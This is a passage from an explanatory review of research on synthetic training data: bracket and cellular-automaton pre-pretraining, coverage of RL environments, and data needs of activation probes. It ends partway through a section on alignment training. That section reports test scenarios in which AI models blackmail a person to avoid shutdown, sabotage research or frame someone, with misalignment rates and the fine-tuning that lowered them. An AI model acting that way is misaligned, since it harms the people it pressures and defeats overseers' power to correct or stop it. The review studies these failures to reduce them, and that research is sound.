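Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models on program-generated strings of brackets. In the language *k*-Dyck, brackets come in *k* types, and each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. With two types, "([])" is allowed and "([)]" is not. English has similar nesting. In "the dogs that the boy feeds bark", the pair "boy feeds" sits inside the pair "dogs bark". A related language, *k*-Shuffle Dyck, lets pairs cross, as in "([)]", as long as every bracket eventually closes. To predict the next symbol in either language, a model has to track which brackets are open. The researchers expected this to prepare it for the grammar of natural language.

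A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, each following the same rule based on its neighbours. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a 12-by-12 grid with one of ten symbols in each cell. For every sequence, a program fills the grid at random and creates a small neural network with random weights to serve as the rule. The network computes each cell's next symbol from the current symbols of that cell and its eight neighbours. The program applies the rule repeatedly and writes out the successive grids as a string of tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. It discards sequences that a standard compression program can shrink to half their size or less, because they are too repetitive. Since each sequence has its own rule, the model has to work the rule out from the earlier grids instead of memorising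 it.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used short exercises like those in an introductory programming course. Given a list such as 4 9 2 9, the model has to copy it, reverse it, sort it (2 4 9 9) or remove the duplicates (4 9 2). Another exercise adds items to a pile and takes them off the top, and the model has to list what is left. The model has to find earlier symbols to copy a list, compare symbols to sort it, and keep track of changes to the pile to list its final contents.

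Different synthetic tasks taught small models different skills. Training on brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98% on a test of recalling one value from a list of 30 pairs. Shuffling the symbols within the best training sequences removed the benefit, so the order of the symbols mattered, not just their mix.

### Less text for the same result

All three groups found that a small amount of such data helped models learn from text. They measured this with the loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the token that comes next, or with perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

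The table compares models that had a synthetic phase with models that trained on text alone.

| Study | Synthetic data | Parameters | Synthetic tokens | Text tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | *k*-Shuffle Dyck | 1 billion | 30 million | 1.63 billion | Same loss with 33% fewer tokens in total |
| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | 400 million | 164 million | 9 billion | 8.6% lower perplexity |
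| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | 3 billion | 164 million | 98 billion | 6% lower perplexity |
| Jiang and colleagues | List exercises | About 124 million | 2.1 million | 655 million | Same loss with 55% of the text |

*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, a later critique by Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), reports an improvement of 5.7% for a cellular-automaton model with 1.6 billion parameters. The critique also shows that the choice of measure affects how large a result looks. The bracket model's saving of a third of its tokens corresponds to a loss only about 0.6% lower, or a perplexity about 2% lower. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small reduction can take many tokens.

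The gains in reasoning after further training were uneven. With 32 attempts per problem, the cellular-automaton model solved 37.9% of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, compared with 36.6% for the model trained on text alone. With four attempts on a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it scored 36.5%, compared with 25.9% for the text-only model.

The brackets' structure seems to matter. In tests on a model with 160 million parameters, Hu and colleagues found that pre-pretraining on random strings was worse than no pre-pretraining. Strings that imitated the brackets' short-range statistics, but not the matching rule, were worse than real bracket strings. Too much bracket training also raised the loss on text, so a small amount worked best.

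Meaningless data may even be better than natural text in the first phase of training. Lee and colleagues found that 164 million automaton tokens gave a 5% lower perplexity than 1.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. However, the text controls in both this study and the bracket study restarted the optimiser between phases. The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and a restart discards the running averages it keeps. Stern and colleagues found that such a restart worsened the final loss of their own text control. A model trained on text in both phases does not need a restart, so the earlier controls may have been weaker than necessary.

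### Where in the network the benefit lies

A language model alternates between attention layers, which pass information between positions in a sequence, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Researchers can find which weights carry the benefit of synthetic training by keeping some of them and replacing the rest with random ones.

Lee and colleagues found that replacing the attention weights hurt performance most for both web text and code, and that keeping the MLP weights hurt performance on web text. Jiang and colleagues also found attention weights more important for pure code, but they found MLP weights more important for natural language. After the list exercises, a model that kept only its MLP weights needed 42% of the usual web text to match the baseline, compared with 55% for a model that kept all its weights.

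The two groups used different synthetic data, and the automaton models were trained on far more of it, so their MLP layers may have become more specialised. Neither group tested this explanation. Transferring the whole model is not always best, since parts of it can learn patterns that suit only the synthetic task.

The bracket study has more direct evidence of reuse. The researchers identified which half of the model's attention heads (the separate units within its attention layers) mattered most for brackets. They then trained the whole model on text and disabled the other half. The model did much better than with a random half disabled, so the heads that mattered for brackets were still important for English.

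### Grammar or retrieval

If brackets teach a model to handle nested grammar, pre-pretraining on them should improve its grammar. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on larger models and more varied text. The models had 500 million, 1 billion or 3 billion parameters and were trained on four mixtures of web pages, code and mathematics. In the bracket condition, they trained for 500 steps on *k*-Shuffle Dyck, then for 10,000 steps on 21 billion tokens of text.

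The bracket models' average score on ten benchmarks rose by 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points at the three sizes. The scores of control models trained on text for the extra 500 steps changed by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

Grammar scores improved less consistently than benchmark scores. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Scores rose in nine of the 12 combinations of model size and text, but the average gain was larger than its variation over the second half of training in only one. Ten of the 12 benchmark gains met that standard. In a longer run on 100 billion tokens of web text, the 3-billion-parameter model finished 1.6 points ahead on the benchmarks but 15.5 points behind on grammar.

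Training on cellular automata, which have no nested grammar, raised the 3-billion-parameter model's benchmark average by 1.2 points, almost as much as training on brackets did. Grammar is therefore a poor explanation for the benchmark gains.

Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that the model learns to retrieve information from far back in a sequence. Each closing bracket matches a particular opening bracket, and each cell in a new grid depends on particular cells in the previous grid. After bracket training, models were better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage in all 12 combinations, and seven of the gains were stable. The benchmark gains were largest on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which usually depends on an earlier sentence.

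Retrieval fits the evidence better than grammar does, but not perfectly. At the end of the 100-billion-token run on web text, retrieval was slightly worse than the baseline's, although the benchmark gain was largest then. In the 21-billion-token runs, the text control also improved retrieval in eight of the 12 combinations but helped little on the benchmarks.

The researchers also use retrieval to explain why training on removing duplicates from lists lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. That task requires a model to know whether a symbol has appeared, but not where. Yet the same task was among the best in Jiang and colleagues' smaller study. The amount of training data may explain the conflict. At the larger study's batch size, 500 steps amount to about a billion tokens, roughly 500 times the 2.1 million that worked well for Jiang and colleagues.

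The gains persisted in a model with 7 billion parameters, though they averaged only 0.6 points. They also depended on the text used in later training. Removing web pages from that text, which left only code and mathematics, cut the gain at 3 billion parameters from 1.9 points to 0.2. Most of these comparisons use only one training run per condition, and steady results across checkpoints of one run don't show that another run would give similar results.

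### A better starting point for the baseline

A network's weights start as random numbers, and the typical size of these numbers affects how well the model learns. Stern and colleagues tested whether pre-pretraining was partly making up for a poorly chosen size.

A replication of the cellular-automaton experiment used a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text. Pre-pretraining lowered perplexity by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% in the original experiment, perhaps because some details of the model and the data split had to be guessed. In the original setup, the numbers that represent each token had a standard deviation of 1. Reducing this to 0.02, a common setting, lowered the perplexity of the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0%. With the same change, the pre-pretrained model did no better than the one trained only on text.

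For a hypothetical baseline with a perplexity of 20, training on cellular automata would lower it to 18.9, while the new starting weights would lower it to 18.2 without extra compute. Combining the two does not give the sum of their improvements, which suggests that the automaton training had mostly been correcting for poor starting weights. Stern and colleagues did not search again for the best number of automaton tokens after changing the starting weights, so they may have missed a small remaining benefit.

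Earlier studies of the starting weights tested a different possibility. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of their pre-pretrained models, which kept the weights' sizes but destroyed their arrangement. Accuracy on simple algorithmic tasks fell sharply, so the models had learned more than a convenient scale for the weights. Lee and colleagues likewise report that their models outperformed a model whose starting weights imitated some simple statistics of trained weights. Both results can be true even if a well-chosen random start works equally well for learning text.

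### Extra compute and equal compute

In an extra-compute comparison, both models train on the same amount of text, and one also trains on synthetic data. This shows whether the synthetic data teach anything useful that the text did not. In an equal-compute comparison, total compute is the same for both models, so the one given synthetic data trains on less text. This is the fairer test of whether synthetic data are valuable to a developer, because a model can improve with added synthetic data even when more training on text would have helped it more.

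Stern and colleagues ran both tests. For the extra-compute test, they trained a 336-million-parameter model on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text. They tried three methods of setting the starting weights and tuned the training settings for each. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, models also trained on brackets or cellular automata beat the best text-only model. With 1 billion, this advantage disappeared under the best of the three methods but remained under the other two.

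These results are good evidence that structure alone can transfer when text is very scarce, though the transfer sometimes took a lot of synthetic data. With 100 million tokens of text, the best bracket model was first trained on a billion bracket tokens.

The equal-compute tests covered three situations:

- Scarce text. The models had only 100 million different tokens of text and a fixed amount of compute. Spending 1%, 5% or 10% of the compute on synthetic data always gave a worse loss than using it to reread the text.
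- Plentiful text. At each of three compute budgets, the researchers searched for the best model size for every method. Text alone had the lowest average loss each time, although some models that spent only 1% on synthetic data were too close to separate from it.
- A long training run. A model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, far more than its size requires for efficient training. Replacing 500 million of them with brackets or automata improved neither its loss nor its average on 22 benchmarks.

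Synthetic data did not beat natural text on validation loss, the loss on text held out from training, in any of these situations. The table gives the results for plentiful text in bits per byte, a form of the loss that does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Lower is better.

| Compute (arithmetic operations) | Text only | Automata, 1% | Automata, 5% | Brackets, 1% | Brackets, 5% |
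|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.9794 | 0.9803 | 0.9830 | 0.9802 | 0.9828 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.9234 | 0.9239 | 0.9272 | 0.9248 | 0.9270 |
| 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8733 | 0.8751 | 0.8765 | 0.8765 | 0.8763 |

Switching raises the loss only slightly, but by about as much as one would expect if the synthetic phase did nothing. In the text-only column, nine times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. On that trend, giving up 5% of the compute would raise the loss by about 0.3%. Using that 5% on automata or brackets raised it by 0.3% to 0.4%. The gap did not clearly shrink as the budgets grew.

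The scarce-text test is not very severe, because the text-only model read its 100 million tokens only about three times, by a standard estimate of training compute. Stern and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text. Their result therefore shows that a second or third pass helps more than synthetic data. The experiment did not test whether this still holds when a model has already read the text many times and gains little from another pass.

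A few benchmark scores were higher with synthetic data, mostly at the smallest budgets. With plentiful text and the least compute, training on a synthetic task of recalling the values of named items raised the average over 22 benchmarks from 0.088 to as much as 0.108. But a control trained first on a different collection of web text scored 0.106, so the gain is not evidence of anything special about synthetic data.

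### Forgetting after the switch to text

Stern and colleagues also tracked how well models remembered the synthetic data. Performance on brackets, automata and code began to decline as soon as training switched to natural text. When the same data instead made up 5% of every batch throughout training, the models kept improving on it. This mixing did not bring a consistent, significant improvement on text, though the researchers had not tuned these runs.

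They suspect that the model loses useful behaviors along with its skill at the synthetic task. Their main evidence is that it got worse at code, which shares many of its tokens with ordinary text. If the model had only stopped predicting unfamiliar symbols, its performance on code should not have declined.

The bracket study's experiment with attention heads gives some reason to doubt this. A head that once matched brackets could adapt to matching nouns with verbs, and the model would then get worse at brackets while still benefiting from its earlier practice. A drop in bracket performance is therefore weak evidence that nothing transferred. Researchers could test this by tracking the same heads as training switches from brackets to English and measuring their effect on both tasks at each stage.

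### Which findings can stand together

Some of the disagreement arises because some comparisons give the model extra compute for synthetic data, while others keep total compute equal. Stern and colleagues found in their experiments that synthetic data can teach something to a model that has read only 100 million tokens of text, but that rereading the text can teach it more.

However, compute does not explain the original bracket result. The 33% saving already accounts for the bracket tokens, which made up less than 3% of the total, so at face value the gain holds at equal compute. The starting weights more likely explain the conflict, since the newer experiments also showed gains at a billion tokens of text when the starting weights were less suitable. Differences in text, tokenisers and model design may matter too. Stern and colleagues cite a replication by Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar that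 reproduced the bracket gain under the original conditions, but not consistently across model sizes, tokenisers and languages.

The benchmark gains at larger scale are harder to dismiss. On one mixture, the 3-billion-parameter model with bracket training scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while the text-only model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. If that result is reliable, a synthetic phase of about a billion tokens saved about 21 billion tokens of text. Stern and colleagues did not train a model that large. In their longest run, benchmark averages varied by about 0.9 points between repetitions, so their study could easily have missed a gain of around one point.

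But Yamaguchi and colleagues used only one method of setting the starting weights, and the choice of method had made the difference in the automaton experiment. Their results show that the benefit can persist with longer training and larger models, but not that it would persist against a better baseline. The most useful next experiment would repeat the 3-billion-parameter comparison with several methods of setting the starting weights and several runs of each, and would count the training on brackets against the text budget.

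## Mismatch in coverage

Training tasks can match the target in difficulty, wording and tools and still leave out some kinds of task that the target includes. Suppose a developer trains a customer-service agent on requests to track orders and get refunds. Real customers also report damaged goods, and the agent handles those reports badly because it never practised them.

| Kind of request | Agent's accuracy | Share of training tasks | Share of target |
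|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking an order | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Refund | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Damaged goods | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Overall score | | 87% | 73% |

The same agent scores 87% on the training mix (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80) and 73% on the target (0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 20), which is 14 points lower.

If the training tasks include every kind of request but in the wrong proportions, the developer can correct this by reweighting. Tracking requests make up 70% of training and 50% of the target, so each one should get a weight of 50/70, or about 0.71. Reweighting can't help with damaged goods, which make up 20% of the target, because the training tasks include no examples to weight. Without examples, the developer also can't discover that the agent's accuracy on these requests is 20%. If more practice made the agent perfect on the other two kinds but no better at damaged goods, it would score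 84% on the target.

Practice with refunds might still improve how the agent handles damaged goods. If you divide the tasks in a target evaluation finely enough, training will almost always lack some kinds, so the number of kinds it covers matters less than how much practice on one kind helps with another.

### Randomised simulators and generated games

Robotics researchers met this problem early because simulated images never quite match camera images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) covered simulated objects with random textures instead of trying to make the images realistic, hoping the model would treat real images as one more variation. A detector trained only on these simulated images located real objects to within 1.5 cm, even with distracting or partly hidden objects in view, and the researchers used it to guide a robot's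 grasp. Variety in the simulated images made up for the lack of real ones, at least on this narrow task.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. In the standard test, described in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), an agent trains on 200 levels of a game in easy mode or 500 in hard mode, then plays levels from the game's full range. Leading RL algorithms do significantly worse on the test levels than on the training levels in all 16 games, so even hundreds of levels can cover a single game poorly.

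The type of variety matters as well. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps a simulated world fixed and varies one feature of its tasks at a time. Greater variety in a first set of tasks reduced the agent's shortfall on a second set. Only one type, in which each version of the task required a different order of steps, also improved the agent's performance on the first set after it trained on the second.

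### Training ranges that include the test

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* tests whether widening the training range until it includes the test conditions always helps, as it should if only coverage matters. It uses 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, and varies five physical properties: mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. Mass varies by up to 15% in either direction in the narrowest of four training ranges, and from half to 1.8 times its normal value in the widest.

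They then tested the agents under two fixed sets of conditions. One was close to normal. In the other, all five properties were outside the narrowest training range. Masses, for example, were 15% to 30% above or below normal. The two widest training ranges included these shifted conditions, but agents trained on them did not consistently beat agents trained on narrower ranges. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, the narrowest range worked well for all three RL algorithms in the study, although it included none of the shifted conditions.

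The researchers suggest that a wider range makes the task harder to learn and gives the agent less practice in each set of conditions. If the simulator picks each property independently from the published ranges, all five fall within the shifted test's ranges in about 3% of training under the second-widest range and 0.2% under the widest. A range can therefore include the test conditions while giving the agent very little practice in them. Agents can also learn from nearby conditions, as the finger task shows, so these percentages alone don't predict performance.

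The results come from the best training run in each setting, which hides how much the runs varied. Training and testing both took place in simulation, so the study can't show how much coverage a real robot would need.

### From one environment to hundreds

For language models, researchers usually increase coverage by adding environments. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 environments by hand, each generating one type of problem, such as sorting a list, solving a sudoku or finding an integral. They set aside 50 environments and used 50 problems from each to make a 2,500-problem test. They formed collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments from the rest, each containing the smaller ones.

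Four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, were trained on each collection using the same settings. Larger collections led to higher accuracy on the 50 unseen environments for all four models. The improvement can't be explained by a larger supply of problems, because even a single environment can generate as many as training requires.

The test environments came from the same library, so they probably shared conventions with the training environments. Six outside benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic provide stronger evidence of transfer. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 training problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on the six benchmarks rose by 3.4 points in about 1,100 hours of GPU time. Continuing to train on the original problems instead added only 0.5 points in 3,600 hours.

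That comparison changed more than the number of environments. The new problems were also unfamiliar, and their difficulty rose as the model improved. Zeng and colleagues found that raising difficulty this way works better than keeping it in a fixed range.

*Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar trend for agents that use tools. As the number of training environments rose from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Environments added after the first 500 helped less. About half of the average gain came from a web search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

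### A thousand synthetic environments

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, automated almost all of the work. Their pipeline, Agent World Model, used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 applications, such as shops and travel services, from the names of 100 popular websites. For each application, GPT-5 wrote ten tasks, a database, tools for using it and code to check the results. This cost about $57 per 100 environments. The pipeline removed near-duplicates and capped the number of applications per category.

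The researchers had the resources to train on only 526 of the environments. They compared their models with two alternatives. One used the same tasks and tools, but GPT-5 generated the tools' responses in place of real code. The other, EnvScaler, had 191 synthetic environments built from existing sets of tasks. The table gives percentage scores on three outside benchmarks, and the τ²-bench scores are single-attempt success rates.

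| Benchmark | Qwen3 model | Untrained | GPT-5 as simulator | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 (calling functions) | 4B | 54.92 | 55.52 | 54.06 | 64.50 |
| BFCLv3 (calling functions) | 8B | 53.83 | 52.53 | 36.83 | 65.94 |
| BFCLv3 (calling functions) | 14B | 61.25 | 67.68 | – | 70.18 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 4B | 15.83 | 13.67 | 28.96 | 22.57 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 8B | 26.44 | 31.30 | 39.39 | 33.45 |
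| τ²-bench (customer service) | 14B | 36.69 | 31.39 | – | 39.03 |
| MCP-Universe (real software) | 4B | 6.15 | 6.15 | 4.47 | 6.70 |
| MCP-Universe (real software) | 8B | 6.70 | 6.15 | 5.59 | 11.17 |
| MCP-Universe (real software) | 14B | 8.38 | 10.62 | – | 12.29 |

Agent World Model raised all nine scores, but some of the gains are tiny. The percentages imply that MCP-Universe had 179 tasks, so the 4B model solved one more task than before and the 8B model solved eight more.

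Some of the weak results match gaps in the training. The training environments included no web searching, and the trained models solved at most two of the 50 web-search tasks in MCP-Universe. The environments also included no cases where the agent should decline to call a tool, and the 8B model's score on the part of BFCLv3 that tests this fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a reward rule that always encouraged tool use, so the reward rule may have mattered as much as the missing cases.

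Coverage explains other results less well. The 8B model trained on tasks that take many steps, but its score rose by only 1.1 points on BFCLv3's multi-turn tasks, compared with 26.7 points on tasks that need few function calls. The training apparently improved individual calls more than the ability to plan a long series of them.

### Whether count, variety or quality explains the gains

When Wang and colleagues trained the 4B model on only 10 of their environments, its performance dropped severely. With 100 it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further. As in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, larger collections were also more varied, so neither result separates the effect of the number of environments from the effect of their variety. Training on a collection of near-identical environments would separate the two, but neither group tested this.

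*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares a varied set of problems with a larger, less varied one. A Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments did better on outside mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. Quantity can't explain that result, but either variety or the source of the problems could.

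Counts are also hard to compare because researchers use the word "environment" for different things. An environment in Zeng and colleagues' work generates a single type of problem, while Corecraft, the simulated computer-parts shop, is one environment that supplied 1,000 varied training tasks. Mehta and colleagues chose realism over a larger number of synthetic tasks, warning that synthetic data can contain artificial patterns that limit transfer.

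The clearest evidence that quality matters comes from experiments that keep the tasks the same. When GPT-5 made up the tools' responses, the 4B and 8B models gained almost nothing on BFCLv3, though the 14B model gained 6.4 points. Changing only how the attempts were scored had a similar effect. The 4B model stayed close to its untrained score of 54.9 when attempts were scored by a language model that did not look at the database (51.9) or by checking code alone (55.7). It reached 64.5 when the language model could also see the code's results. All three versions presumably learned under the same formatting rule, so better formatting probably does not explain most of the gain.

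A collection of environments that covers the target evaluation may beat a larger, better-made one that doesn't. GPT-5.1 classified 57% of EnvScaler's tasks as blocked by faults, compared with 14% of Agent World Model's. Yet models trained on EnvScaler, which has fewer than half as many environments, scored higher on τ²-bench at both sizes tested. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's starting tasks overlapped with τ²-bench. The EnvScaler models were also trained with both SFT and RL, which may have helped.

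Variety is the hardest of the three explanations to test because researchers lack a good measure of it. Wang and colleagues compared the wording of their environments' descriptions, databases and tools, and found that the differences between new environments stayed roughly constant as the collection grew. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues that such measures capture surface differences but may miss the abilities a model learns. A hotel-booking site and a library catalogue would be described differently, for example, but an agent may use the same few steps in both. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* also notes that methods for checking correctness are well established, while those for evaluating diversity need more research.

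### How far one kind stands in for another

A more useful measure would show how much training on one kind of task reduces the need for examples of another. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured this for activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a conversation. Developers use probes to monitor deployed models with little compute, and usually train them on synthetic conversations.

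Checkervarty trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The tests covered four kinds of conversation for high stakes, four for harmfulness, and six for instruction-following. The high-stakes kinds included medical records and doctor–patient dialogues. Failures to follow an instruction included refusing a harmless request and contradicting a document the user had supplied.

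The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. To compare how quickly probes learned, Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's scores:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training samples, *L* is the starting score, *U* is the score the curve approaches, and *k* controls the curve's steepness. The half-gain size *m* is the number of samples that produces half of the improvement from *L* to *U*, because the denominator is 2 when *n* = *m*.

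For each kind of conversation, Checkervarty trained one probe on that kind alone, one on a mixture of all kinds, and one on the mixture without that kind. The table shows the medians for both generated and real conversations.

| Probe for | Samples | Half-gain size, same kind only | Half-gain size, mixture | Gain kept without that kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Generated | 6.9 | 7.9 | 95% |
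| High stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 95% |
| Harmful replies | Generated | 7.2 | 18 | 90% |
| Harmful replies | Real | 8.9 | 20 | 76% |
| Following instructions | Generated | 11 | 117 | 67% |
| Following instructions | Real | 17 | 75 | 51% |

Probes needed only about 7 to 17 samples of any single kind to learn it halfway. They differed mainly in how much training on the other kinds helped. Training on medical records gave a probe nearly everything it needed to recognise high stakes in other conversations, whereas training on unjustified refusals did little to help a probe detect contradictions.

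With generated mixtures, the instruction probes needed about 10 times as many samples as the other two types, but only about 1.6 times as many with samples of one kind. In base-10 logarithms, these gaps are 0.99 and 0.21, so coverage accounts for (0.99 − 0.21) / 0.99, or 79%, of the difference. For real conversations, coverage accounts for 66%.

The percentages are uncertain. Leaving out one kind of conversation changed the 66% to between 53% and 77%, depending on which kind was left out. About a third of the fitted half-gain sizes had error ranges spanning more than a factor of ten. The broad pattern is more trustworthy because it appeared in both real and generated conversations.

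Coverage also affects how quickly a probe learns more than its final performance. Probes trained on real samples of the right kind reached almost perfect scores, while those trained on generated samples levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. More samples of the same kind did not close this gap, which Checkervarty attributes to how the generators portrayed each kind of conversation. This mismatch in meaning can remain even after a developer has covered every kind of conversation.

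### Predicting transfer without target data

Developers could use a related test before they have any target data. They would list the kinds of conversation they expect, generate labelled samples of each, train a probe on one kind and score it on the others. The average score, *T*, is 1 if the probe transfers perfectly to the other kinds and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

Checkervarty turns *T* into an estimate of how many mixed samples are worth one sample of the right kind. If every kind can replace every other, the answer is 1. If there are *K* equally common kinds and none can replace another, only one sample in *K* is useful, so the answer is *K*. A straight line between these two cases gives

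$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K - 1)(1 - T)$$

For the instruction probes, *K* is 6 and *T* was 0.80 on generated samples, so the estimate is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3, but the measured median was 6.3. On real samples, *T* was 0.59, which gives an estimate of 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The generated kinds seem to have resembled one another more than the real ones did. A developer with only generated samples could therefore overestimate transfer.

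The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 kinds on real samples and 8 of 13 on generated ones. That standard is fairly easy, since guessing 2.7 for every kind, a number chosen with hindsight, would have met it for 10 of the 14 on real samples. *T* was better at ranking the three types of probe by how much data they needed, although three is few to rank. It couldn't rank the six kinds of instruction failure.

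The same approach might work for full models. A developer could divide the proxy into kinds of task and use a transfer matrix to estimate how much data each kind needs. For example, based on the four-domain matrix described earlier, logic would need its own data, while maths might need little.

The formula's predictions may be worse for full models than for probes. The formula assumes that irrelevant kinds do no harm beyond taking up space. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged, whereas RL and SFT change the model itself and can damage skills it already has. Training a full model is also far more expensive than fitting a probe, and Checkervarty fit more than 9,000 probes for the generated-sample analysis alone. Developers could run the test on a small model instead, but nobody has shown that its pattern of transfer would match a large model's.

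A fair trial would use the matrix to predict which of several proxies will help most on a target, and record the predictions before training on the proxies and measuring the target scores. The target should include some kinds of task missing from the developer's list, because the test can't detect such omissions. In the customer-service example, tracking requests and refunds might transfer to each other perfectly, but the developer still wouldn't know about damaged goods until customers reported them.

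## Training models to behave well on stand-in tasks

Developers who want a model to behave ethically can't list in advance every situation it will face, so they train it on stand-in tasks and hope that good conduct transfers more widely. They also can't safely wait for failures and then train on those cases, as a company might after complaints that its customer-service agent mishandles damaged goods, because a single failure in an unforeseen situation might do serious harm.

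People can usually recognise bad conduct, unlike errors in the ungradable research tasks described earlier, but tests for it are easy to spoil. A scenario in which a model could blackmail someone is useful because it may indicate how the model would behave in other situations. If developers train on close copies of that scenario, the model's score may improve while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same, and they lose one of their few ways of detecting bad behaviour.

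Much of this research uses scenarios from a 2025 Anthropic study of agentic misalignment, the company's term for harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative while working as an agent. In one scenario, the model handles a fictional organisation's email and learns that the man about to shut the model down is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose him.

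### Good actions and good reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour from its Claude models. The main measure was the average misalignment rate over three kinds of scenario, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

The researchers attribute the misbehavior to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar agentic situation falls back on what it learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, some of it from science fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

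They first generated tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 10,000 responses in which the model had not taken the unethical option, but the misalignment rate only fell to 15%. Next, they generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents in the world, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses discussed the model's ethics and values more often, whereas the old ones might simply ignore the unethical option. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

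The researchers also built a dataset of conversations that looked much less like the tests. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, so the model has no tools and takes no action itself.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
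| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data therefore had a retained gain of roughly 100%, with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. The advice-trained model also did better than either model trained on test-like data in a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. This result is stronger evidence of transfer than the tie on the original scenarios, because neither dataset was built to resemble the assessment.

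Advice data worked much better when Claude rewrote its answers. To make the data, Claude wrote and revised a user's request based on part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It then answered the request and rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, and the advice format produced only about 3 of the 21 percentage points of improvement. Skipping the revision of the request raised the rate to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

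This result complicates the comparison with test-like data. The researchers describe rewriting answers against the constitution only for the advice data, so the two datasets differ in both the type of task and how Claude produced the answers. Test-like scenarios might have needed fewer tokens if their answers had been rewritten the same way. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of giving reasons, since the better answers may have been more careful or consistent in other ways.

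Of Anthropic's released models, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

### Constitutional documents, stories and unused tools

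If a model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pre-training, developers could try to change what it learned. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a base model on model-written texts that resemble ordinary pre-training data. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs behaving admirably. The stories did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios.

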